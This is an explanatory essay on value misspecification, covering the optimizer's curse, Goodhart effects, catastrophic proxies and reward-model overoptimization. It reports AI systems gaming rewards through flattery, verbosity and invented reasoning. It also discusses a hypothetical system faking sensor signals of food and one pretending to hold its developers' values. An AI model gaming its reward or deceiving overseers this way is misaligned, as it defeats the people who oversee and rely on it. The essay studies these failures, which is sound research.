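The season (10, 1, 10) may have a far bigger crop than any on record, but the hypotheses agree on it because people still eat everything. They disagree when the difference between the amount picked and the amount eaten changes, and that difference never varied in the data.

In general, a linear hypothesis rates a plan x at w · x, the sum of the variables multiplied by their weights. Let δ be the difference between the weights of two hypotheses. If both fit the data, δ · x is zero for every recorded case. A plan that starts from a recorded case and moves away from it by m therefore produces a gap of

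δ · m.

In the example, δ is (1, 0, −1). The move from (3, 1, 3) to (10, 1, 0) is (7, 0, −3), so the gap is 7 + 3 = 10. Moves at right angles to δ don't change the gap, which grows in proportion to how far the plan moves along δ.

A and B are only two of the hypotheses that fit. For any number t, the formula

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + t(x₁ − x₃)

gives every recorded season the same rating. Setting t to 1 gives A, and setting it to 0 gives B. With t at −1, only the crates that people eat count, and the rating of (10, 1, 0) falls to 1. In general that plan gets 11 + 10t, which can be any number at all. The data place no limit on the disagreement, so its size depends entirely on which values of t seemed plausible beforehand. Anyone who knows why people grow tomatoes would favour a value near −1.

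Real records seldom contain a perfect coincidence. Suppose that picking and eating typically differ by 0.1 crates, that the grower's ratings have a random error of 0.5 points, and that we already know everything about the formula except t. Twenty seasons then determine t with a standard error of

0.5 / (0.1 × √20) ≈ 1.1.

The rating of (10, 1, 0) is ten times as sensitive, so it is uncertain by about 11 points. If picking and eating typically differed by a whole crate, the uncertainty would be about 1.1 points. Without that extra variation, the agent would need 2,000 seasons instead of twenty to get the same precision, so a few unusual records can be more informative than many ordinary ones.

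Nonlinear hypotheses can also disagree when a variable leaves its recorded range. The grower's satisfaction may stop rising after five crates. If no record has more than four, a hypothesis that levels off at five and one that keeps rising fit the records equally well, but they disagree about (10, 1, 10) too.

### More directions, more chances to disagree

With twenty records and 1,000 variables, the weights of a linear hypothesis can change in at least 980 independent ways without affecting the rating of any record. If a plan differs from past seasons in only one respect, its rating may depend on just one of these changes, but the rating of a plan with hundreds of variables at their limits could depend on most of them.

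Suppose two hypotheses have a 2% chance of differing by an amount that matters along any one untested direction, independently of the other directions. If a plan moves along ten such directions, the chance that the hypotheses differ by that much on at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For 100 directions, it is about 87%.

Differences between two hypotheses can also cancel out. If hypothesis A rates the inedible crop ten points higher than B does, but rates the loss of the neighbours' water ten points lower, both give the whole plan the same rating. They still rate its parts differently, so their ratings of a slightly different plan would differ.

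Many differences rarely cancel exactly. Suppose the plan moves along m untested directions, and each adds an independent gap between the two hypotheses' scores, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The variances add, so the total gap has a standard deviation of √m. With 100 directions it is 10 points, not 100, because positive and negative gaps largely offset each other. But if the gaps are normally distributed, the chance that the two scores are within one point of each other falls from 68% with one direction to 8% with 100.

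Both calculations assume independence. If one hypothesis gives less weight to everything that affects the grower, most of the gaps have the same sign, so little cancels out. The hypotheses might also treat the 100 variables as five groups, such as the grower's health or the safety of the food, and differ only about the weight of each group. The chance of a difference is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. So the number of variables a plan changes matters less than the number of separate ways in which plausible hypotheses could value those changes.

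### Novelty that nobody cares about

Hypotheses can agree about the value of a plan even when it is extremely unfamiliar. If every plausible hypothesis gives the colour of the flowerpots a weight of zero, that part of δ is zero, and painting all the pots purple adds nothing to the gap. Novelty therefore leads to disagreement only if some of it concerns things whose value is in doubt.

A system may not know which things matter to people. Soares imagines one that has learned from examples of happy people and of suffering people, and that asks its programmers about whatever the examples left open. It asks about wind patterns for a week and differences in elevation for another, and the programmers lose interest before it asks whether people need brains. A person would find it obvious that brains matter more than wind or elevation, but a system without that background could have plausible hypotheses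 that disagree about all three.

The objection is therefore right about people's values but only partly right about a system's hypotheses. If a system has poor background knowledge, its hypotheses will disagree about almost everything, including things nobody cares about. Better knowledge removes the irrelevant disagreements, so the ones that remain are more likely to matter.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

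Hypotheses can also agree about a plan and all be wrong, because the region of disagreement depends on which hypotheses are in V. If every hypothesis about the greenhouse leaves out the neighbours' water, they can all give a high score to a plan that empties the well. An agent that considers only values of t between 0.9 and 1.1 will rate the inedible crop at 20 to 22 points, a narrow range even if the right rating is 1.

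Methods that rely on disagreement usually assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. MIRI calls this assumption one of the main problems with these methods, because the hypotheses must fit inside the system and the world they describe is too large to fit. Taylor and colleagues explain that if a tank classifier had a variable for how much light levels matter to the label, it could automatically become uncertain about pictures whose label depends on that variable. They add that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

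People who collect training examples have the same difficulty, as in Soares's case, where the examples don't include a machine that imitates happiness. Systems trained on the same examples can share the resulting error, which is one reason their agreement is weak evidence of safety.

### Faces with noses

Other critics accept the logic but doubt that modern training data leave much undetermined. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, responds to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that has every human value except the dislike of boredom, and so fills the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that removing a whole component of value reveals little about the effects of smaller errors.

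Grace compares this with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face, so one could call faces fragile too. But programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks people forget boredom in the same way when they write down their values from memory. A system that learned values from a great deal of data would make smaller errors of a different kind. She once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but expects that developers could make such failures very rare.

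Grace also argues that small errors in an AI's values may be tolerable. People's values differ even after careful thought, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how that thinking went. Human values therefore cover a range, and leaving the future to an AI whose values fall within it might be no worse than leaving it to some other person. Grace says she can't describe a difference in values that is small enough to survive a lot of training and still disastrous. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

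This argument is strong where the data vary. The written record describes many ruined harvests, dry wells and exhausted farmers, so a system that learns from it has far more evidence than twenty good seasons would provide. In these descriptions, picking and eating don't always coincide, so A and B no longer look the same.

The comparison with faces is weaker, because generating a typical example is a different task from finding the best one. A face generator imitates the spread of faces in its training photographs, so its pictures resemble those photographs. A generator trained on the grower's records would likewise produce seasons in which people eat all the tomatoes, and A and B agree about those seasons. An agent that maximizes the rating under A has a reason to produce the season (10, 1, 0) if it can't pick as many crates any other way. Realistic faces show that a system has learned what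 typical faces look like, but they don't test how it would rate something unlike any of its training photographs.

MIRI's talk describes what can happen when somebody searches for such cases. Researchers took a picture that a classifier correctly labelled as a panda, with 57% confidence. They made a tiny, carefully chosen change to it, and the classifier labelled it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The classifier worked on ordinary photographs, and the researchers had to search deliberately to find the failure.

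How much this reply matters depends on how the agent chooses. The face comparison works much better for a quantilizer, or any other agent that stays near a base distribution of human behaviour, because such an agent mostly meets cases like those in the data. Grace also doubts that developers will want strong maximizers. If a slightly wrong goal leads a maximizer to very bad results, its users will suffer from milder versions of the same problem and have a reason to prefer a less single-minded agent.

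### Language models that know what people value

Matthew Barnett made a related argument in 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, gave generally reasonable answers to ethical questions and mostly did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. He thought developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an average person's judgement. MIRI's researchers had written about how hard it would be to specify such a function, so Barnett thought they should become more optimistic.

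Barnett was interested in whether a system can state its judgements where people can inspect and use them. He did not say that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them. He also rejected the idea that the function has to be better than ordinary human judgement. In Yudkowsky's story about the burning building, for example, the wish left out things its user would have thought of straight away, such as the mother's health.

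This argument about undetermined data is convincing for plans that people can understand from a description. A language model could easily identify what was wrong with a greenhouse that had a record crop, poisoned fruit and a grower who never rests, and models have become far more capable since 2023. The argument is less convincing for plans so strange that people would disagree about them, or whose consequences nobody can describe. Average human judgement is a poor guide to such plans, and a model that reproduced it perfectly would also reproduce its uncertainty.

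Yudkowsky replied, much as he did in the later note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that the hard part is getting the complexity of human values into a system's goals, not its knowledge. Soares had drawn the same distinction with an example from biology. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Another participant in the discussion compared Barnett's proposal to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also easy to specify but doesn't solve the alignment problem. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. One critic also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have them.

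It is hard to test what a system wants, as opposed to what it knows, because different goals can also fit the same training data. Taylor and colleagues describe developers who train a system to put food in a room. A camera and a scale monitor the room, and a person presses a button whenever food appears. Suppose the system could make an object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the person. The goal of providing food and the goal of producing the right signals fit every training case equally well, because the signals have always come from real food. A system that knows exactly what a sandwich is could have either goal, so teaching it more about sandwiches would not help decide between them. The developers would need cases in which the signals don't match the food, and a way to reward the system correctly in those cases.

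## Whether search selects the plans on which the hypotheses disagree

Two value hypotheses that fit the same records may rate most plans alike. Suppose they differ enough to matter on 1% of the plans open to the greenhouse agent. An agent that picked at random would choose one of these plans 1% of the time. An agent selects for disagreement if its method makes it choose them more often than that. It can do so without looking for disagreement, or even having a second hypothesis.

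### The optimizer's curse

The mechanism is familiar from decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the error in each estimate averages zero, the highest estimate will tend to be too high, because an error in an option's favour makes it more likely to rank highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

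In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. This average rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2.5 with 100. The figure for 100 is half the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives as 5.015. For a million options, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate 4.86 in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*.

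Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't depend on normal errors. Write V for estimates and μ for true values. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Then

Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ.

The left inequality holds because no true value is higher than μⱼ, and the right one because no estimate is higher than Vᵢ. The last expression averages zero because option j is identified by its true value, not its estimate. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages zero or more.

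An overestimate need not mean a bad choice. When all the options are worth the same, the analyst is disappointed but loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate. When the options differ a lot, the best one usually gets the highest estimate. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, this happens 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is on average 0.54 too high. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, it happens 98% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributed to a mistake in their simulation.

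The curse does more damage when some estimates are much less reliable than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal's introduction for people who compare charities, points out that an option can rank above another just because its estimate is more uncertain. Suppose the greenhouse agent considers a million familiar plans, which it rates with an error of 1 point, and 100 strange ones, which it rates with an error of 3 points, and all of them are equally good. The highest rating among the familiar plans is on average 4.9 points too high, and the highest among the strange ones is on average 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 points too high. The agent picks a strange plan more than 99% of the time, although only about one plan in 10,000 is strange.

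Hypotheses fitted to past seasons tend to disagree most about unfamiliar plans. A search that favours plans with unreliable ratings therefore also favours unfamiliar plans on which the hypotheses disagree.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and pulling it towards the value expected beforehand. If true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 around zero, an agent should halve a rating whose error is 1 point and divide by ten a rating whose error is 3 points. The strange plan's rating then falls from 7.5 to 0.75 and the familiar plan's from 4.9 to about 2.4, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. This is a serious difficulty here, because twenty ordinary seasons contain little evidence about how badly a hypothesis errs on strange ones.

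### Errors that many plans share

Errors that raise every option's estimate by the same amount do not affect which option wins. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for one oil field that all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the options are equally good and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the winner's overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.75, the winning estimate among a million options is about 2.4 standard deviations too high, instead of 4.9.

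Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two kinds of error in a formula. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. Leaving out the shared error, which averages zero on fresh questions, the best-scoring rewrite is too high by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores within one group of rewrites, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences in quality, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are rewrites in the group.

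In the main experiment, each round produced four rewrites, and the models reused the same questions every round. The final score exceeded the models' accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This supports the general effect, though the formula assumes fresh questions each round.

The same formula gives the gap between two value hypotheses' ratings of the plan that one of them rates highest. Call "more tomatoes are better" the yield hypothesis, and the version that also requires twenty free hours a week the leisure hypothesis. For illustration, suppose each hypothesis's rating of a plan is the sum of a part common to both hypotheses and a part specific to that hypothesis, and that all these parts are independent and normal with a variance of 1. The common part takes the place of real quality, so h² is ½ and σ is √2. For a million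 plans, κ is 4.86, and the gap is 3.4.

An agent that picks the plan with the highest yield rating therefore picks one that the yield hypothesis rates about 3.4 points higher than the leisure hypothesis does. Fewer than one random plan in 100 has a gap that large in that direction. The agent selects for disagreement even though it never consults the leisure hypothesis. If the peculiar parts had a variance of only 0.01, the average gap would be about 0.05 points. So even strong search finds little disagreement when the hypotheses are close everywhere, though it may still exploit an error they share.

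### When large errors are common

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much this rarity matters. A post that led to the paper, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains the idea with a score U = V + X, where V is true value and X is an independent error.

If a plan's true value V and error X are both standard normal and add up to a score of 12, an even split of 6 points each has a probability density e³⁶ times that of 12 points of error and no value. About half the score of the highest-scoring plans is therefore real value. Extreme values are much less rare in heavy-tailed distributions. If both densities are proportional to e^(−√|x|), the plan with only error is about four times as likely as the balanced one. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, stronger selection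 eventually increases only the error, and the average true value of the selected plans falls back to that of plans picked at random. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while achieving no more real value than the base model.

Light-tailed errors are only partly reassuring, because the errors may depend on how good the plan is. In one example from the post, a plan's true value V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. All excellent plans are rated exactly right, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre plans with large positive errors. However strong the selection, the true value of the chosen plan averages no more than about 1. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every plan, the average true value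 would rise without limit as selection got stronger.

A reviewer of the post objected that V and X are unlikely to be independent in the cases people worry about. Smiles are a good sign of happiness among ordinary humans, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. Another reader complained that "catastrophic" is too strong for an outcome no worse than the starting point. One author replied that nothing worse is possible with independent errors, and that outcomes in which the proxy works against true value are probably more important overall. The model is therefore better at explaining why optimization can be useless than why it can be destructive.

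### One choice, several ways of combining hypotheses

An agent that keeps several hypotheses has to combine their ratings of each plan, and the method it uses can reverse which plan ranks higher. Suppose plan A continues the grower's present schedule and plan B fills every free hour with pruning.

| | Yield hypothesis | Leisure hypothesis | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
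| Plan B | 60 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

An agent picks plan B, on which the hypotheses disagree, if it acts on the yield hypothesis alone or maximizes the average. An agent that maximizes the worst case avoids that disagreement by picking plan A.

For two hypotheses, the worst-case rating equals the average of their ratings minus half the gap between those ratings. For plan B, that is 20 − 40 = −20. The agent can also use a smaller penalty, subtracting λ times half the gap. Plan B then scores 20 − 40λ and plan A still scores 10, so the agent switches to plan A once λ exceeds 0.25. A negative λ describes an agent that seeks out disagreement, for example to learn from the result.

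Choosing the plan with the highest average rating favors disagreement less clearly than plan B suggests. In the earlier model with two independent peculiar parts of equal variance, the average of the two ratings is independent of the gap between them, so choosing the highest average doesn't produce an unusual gap. It does favor disagreement when strange plans have larger errors. If each hypothesis rates familiar plans with an error of 1 point and strange ones with an error of 3, averaging two independent hypotheses divides both errors by √2. Strange plans still have three times the error and still win if all plans are equally good. Averaging many independent hypotheses would help more when the plans really differ, because the errors would eventually become small compared with the true differences.

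The choice also depends on the weights. If the agent gives the yield hypothesis a probability w, plan B's average is 80w − 20, which exceeds plan A's average of 10 only when w is above 3/8. The ratings also need a common scale. Multiplying all the leisure ratings by ten leaves that hypothesis's ranking of the plans unchanged, but with equal weights the average becomes 55 for plan A and −70 for plan B, so the agent switches from plan B to plan A.

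### A proxy that is wrong about one state

Cross and colleagues study an agent that acts on a single value function that is almost perfectly right. They define an optimizer as any rule that takes a target function g, a starting distribution p over states of the world and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns a new distribution. When k is zero, it returns p. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, all the probability moves to states where g is arbitrarily close to its highest value. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, gives each state x a probability proportional to p(x)e^(kg(x)). An agent with a KL penalty of strength β ends up with the same distribution when k = 1/β.

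Let f be the human value function. Cross and colleagues call a proxy g catastrophic if the expected value of f approaches its lowest possible level as k grows, for every starting distribution and every optimizer. They call it η-catastrophic if the expected value of f ends up at η or below.

In their first model, the world has finitely many states, all values lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that g differs from f on at most a fraction β of the states. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If f varies between states but is below 1 in every state, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, so the guarantee excludes catastrophe only if it allows no errors. The proof constructs such a proxy by setting g to 1 in the worst state and equal to f everywhere else.

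Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People give a rating of 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, and 0.7 or 0.4 to the states in which only one turns, depending on which train it is. If both turn, they crash, and people rate that at 0. The proxy's ratings are the same except for the crash, which it rates at 1.

An agent that set the switches at random would choose the one arrangement on which the hypotheses disagree a quarter of the time, while a strong optimizer chooses it almost every time. Twenty switches have about a million arrangements, so a random setting would almost never be the single one that the proxy gets wrong. The table shows the expected human value when a Boltzmann optimizer starts from random settings. The values for the larger junction are calculated assuming that human ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 and that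 the proxy is wrong only about the worst arrangement.

| Optimizing power k | Two switches | Twenty switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 150 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the larger junction, optimization appears to work very well until the agent is strong enough to find the one bad arrangement. When the error is rarer, the improvement lasts longer and there is less warning.

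The direction of the error matters. If the proxy instead rated the best arrangement of the small junction at 0.1, the agent would choose the arrangement worth 0.7 and people would lose only 0.2. If the proxy rated the crash at 0.3, people would lose nothing. An agent that acts on one hypothesis tends to choose plans that this hypothesis rates higher than the others do, and to avoid plans that it rates lower.

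Having several perfect states also helps. If f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must downgrade every perfect state as well as promote the worst one. If 100,000 of a million arrangements were perfect, the proxy would have to be wrong about more than 10% of the million.

### Spikes

The second model of Cross and colleagues describes the world by n variables, each between 0 and 1. The value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Training now guarantees that, on test cases drawn from a given probability density, g and f differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every such f and every positive α and β.

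The construction makes g from f by slightly trimming f's highest and lowest values, by less than α. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the state people consider worst, and a similar downward spike elsewhere so that g also reaches 0. The spikes can be as narrow as necessary, so test cases fall on them with probability less than β. Because g is highest where f is lowest, a strong enough optimizer will choose the worst state. Testing that state would give little protection, since a spike could be right beside it.

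With many variables, such a spike in a value function need not be narrow in the ordinary sense. If there are 100 variables that each range from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.5 around the centre reaches both ends of every variable's range. It still fills less than 10⁻⁶⁹ of the space, so test cases drawn uniformly would never hit it. A proxy could be wrong over a region that wide and pass every test.

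A bound on average error allows this because an optimizer changes which cases count. Let e(x) be the error in the rating of case x, D the distribution of training cases and π the distribution of cases the agent brings about. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √C × √E_D[e²], where C = E_D[(π/D)²].

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a coefficient of this kind to bound the error of systems trained on human feedback, and describes it as an amplification factor for behaviour that visits regions rare in the training data. Suppose the typical error in training is 0.01. If the agent always brings about a case that made up one millionth of the training distribution, C is a million and the error could be as large as 10. For a quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of D, C is 10 and the average error is at most about 0.03. The actual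 errors may be far smaller than these limits.

### Naming every attribute is not enough

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about proxies that omit something people care about. Cross and colleagues suppose in their third model that training has removed that problem. Both f and g increase in every attribute, and they differ only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another. An agent that optimizes g therefore ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases.

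Some states on that frontier may be very bad. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people value some state on the frontier at η or less. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some such proxy, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

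The loss from a wrong exchange rate between attributes depends on the feasible set. Suppose people value a state at 2a + b and the proxy scores it at a + 2b, where neither attribute can be negative. If a + b can be at most 10, the best state for people is (10, 0), worth 20 to them, but optimizing the proxy leads to (0, 10), worth 10. If a² + b² can be at most 100, the best state for people is about (8.9, 4.5), worth 22.4, but optimizing the proxy leads to about (4.5, 8.9), worth 17.9. The same error loses half the value in the first case and a fifth in the second. A proxy with a less regular shape could still lead to (0, 10) in the second case.

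A frontier state can also be the worst feasible state, but only if every feasible state that is worse in one attribute is better in another. Cross and colleagues consider feasible sets with such a state unnatural, so their third result is much milder than the one about spikes. An agent that cares about everything people care about can still disappoint them badly, but it will rarely make the world as bad as it could be.

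### Whether training would produce such proxies

The three results show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies which pass a strict test would serve people well. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

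There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and a spike takes extra information to describe. At the junction with twenty switches, specifying which arrangement is the exception takes about 20 bits, and saying that there is an exception takes perhaps ten more. If each bit halves a function's probability, the proxy with that particular exception is about a billion times less likely than the correct function.

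But there are also about a million arrangements that could be the exception. Each proxy with one exception is about a billionth as likely as the correct function, so together they are about a thousandth as likely. Most of these exceptions concern mediocre arrangements, and the training data would rule out any proxy whose exception appeared in it. So in this example, simplicity makes a proxy with an exception somewhere uncommon, and one whose exception is the worst state extremely unlikely. These probabilities also depend on the language used to describe the functions. Cross and colleagues point out that changing the universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that defines description length, can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

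The reply from simplicity therefore works fairly well against spikes in the proxy. It fails when the true values contain a complication that the proxy is too simple to include. For example, "more tomatoes are better" is simpler than the same rule with a clause about free time.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an exact example of this. In greenhouse terms, suppose the crop rises steadily with the heating, reaches 100 crates at 99% of full power and then drops to nothing at 100% because the plants scorch. An analyst has unlimited records, spread evenly over all settings, and fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is about 6 crates. It predicts 99.5 crates at full power, so an agent that trusts it chooses full power and harvests nothing. If the drop begins at 99.99% instead, the typical error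 falls to 0.6 crates, but the agent still harvests nothing. A model can therefore have low training error and still lead to the highest possible regret, which is the difference between the best attainable result and the actual one.

Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one variable. They expect realistic problems with many variables to leave much more room for errors in rarely visited places.

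Their other example has no cliff, and the correct function is among those the learner can represent. An agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. Each refugee's prospects are b times a personal score x in either city. Because almost everyone in the records went to B, the data can't show whether x matters in both cities or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that prefers small weights, splits the weight equally between a term for x in both cities and a term for x in city B only. For a refugee with x = −1 and b = 10, the fitted model predicts −10 in city B and −5 in city A, but the true value is −10 in both. The agency would move everyone with a negative score to city A and expect an average gain of about 0.2b over leaving everyone in B, but nobody would benefit.

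Bastani and colleagues also tested the effect in a realistic simulation of refugee placement in the United States, in which no assignment could raise expected employment. Standard evaluation methods still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real placements had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. Those published gains may still be real, and one of the research groups has since established gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicting unobserved outcomes.

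In the two-city example, a second model trained on fresh records would divide the weight in the same way, so the two models would agree on the same mistaken prediction. A preference for simplicity can thus hide a disagreement instead of resolving it, because every model the agency trains makes the same compromise between two explanations that both still fit the records.

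## What experiments with learned objectives have found

The two-city example can be solved by hand, but with neural networks, researchers have to run the search to see what it finds. In most of these experiments, they train a network to score images, designs or pieces of text, search for something that scores high, and then check the result with a human judge, a physical test or another network.

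### Pictures that look like static

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran a well-known early experiment of this kind in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). They started from random images, mutated them, and kept the ones that an image classifier labelled with the most confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits was soon 99.99% confident in its labels for images that look to people like television static. A classifier of everyday objects was harder to fool this way, so they instead evolved small programs that draw regular patterns, and the median confidence reached 88%. Many of these pictures had some feature of the object the classifier named, such as the red stitching of a baseball, without the object itself.

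The classifiers had been trained to tell one digit or object from another, but not to tell digits from static. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that search can find unfamiliar cases with badly wrong scores. It is weaker evidence that search pushes variables to extreme values, because the pixels of the static images started at random values and nothing pushed a pixel that hardly affected the score away from its starting value, as with the radio station in the greenhouse example.

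Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether images evolved to fool one network would fool a second. Many fooled both, while others fooled only the first, so comparing the two networks would expose only the images that didn't fool both. The researchers then retrained the networks with fooling images added as a separate class and ran the search again. The object classifier's median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88% to about 12%, but the digit classifier was as easy to fool as before.

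### Designs that leave the data

Engineers deliberately optimize designs against learned models. They may have performance measurements for a few thousand materials or proteins, but testing new ones is expensive. They train a network on the measurements, then change a design step by step to raise its predicted score. The design soon becomes too different from the measured examples for the network to predict accurately, and the network tends to overestimate the performance of the designs the search finds.

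Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). Their network f learns to minimize

½ E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E_search[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)]),

where y is the measured performance of design x. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. For the second, the researchers run the search during training, lower the network's scores for the designs it finds, and raise the scores of recorded designs to compensate. A larger α makes the network more sceptical of anything a search would choose. The method beat a number of earlier ones at designing proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials. This is indirect evidence for the diagnosis, since a correction aimed at designs outside the data would do little good if the errors were somewhere else.

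Caution of this sort may not last if training continues. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines language models that first learn from a fixed dataset, under a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and then train against a live reward signal. It reports that models given a stronger penalty in the first stage exploited errors in the reward more in the second, because the second stage took them to cases outside the dataset. Developers had assumed that a stronger penalty would make the second stage safer. The reward came from three copies of one small model, each trained on a different resampling of the same data, so the copies probably shared many errors.

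### Curves of proxy against true reward

Much of the recent evidence comes from reward models. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use these scores to train language models.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a learned score is optimized too far. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

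In the simplest form of this search, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. The KL divergence from the original model is then about log n − (n − 1)/n. Write d for the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best results would come from choosing among about 150 answers, and it would take about 24 million answers to end up no better than at the start. The proxy score rises the whole way. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse at the railway junction with twenty switches, so developers who kept checking true quality would have time to notice it.

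*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, in selection among finished answers, and in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It attributes the pattern to optimization forcing a system into the proxy's null space, meaning changes that do not affect the proxy's score. This explanation is close to Russell's claim, but the survey's examples fit it only in part. Long-winded answers, flattery and invented reasoning all raise the score, so the reward model is giving those features too much weight, not ignoring them. The explanation does fit the loss of quality that comes with them, which the score does not reflect.

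### More data raises the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons that the proxies learned from, but found no simple rule for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, and in its experiments the highest gold reward a proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

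For the smallest proxy, the proposed √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't distinguish it from the proposed curve. The √(log M) curve fit the larger proxies better. The same trend held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

The theory behind the rule uses the maximum of many normal draws, as the optimizer's curse does. Suppose every possible answer has an independent true reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. However clever the agent is, it can do no better than find the best of the answers that appear in the data. If a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, then

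gain ≤ σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

An agent with a KL budget of K is also limited to a gain of σ√(2K), and the lower of the two bounds applies. When p is 1, the gain can be at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data, because the comparisons can't support a larger one.

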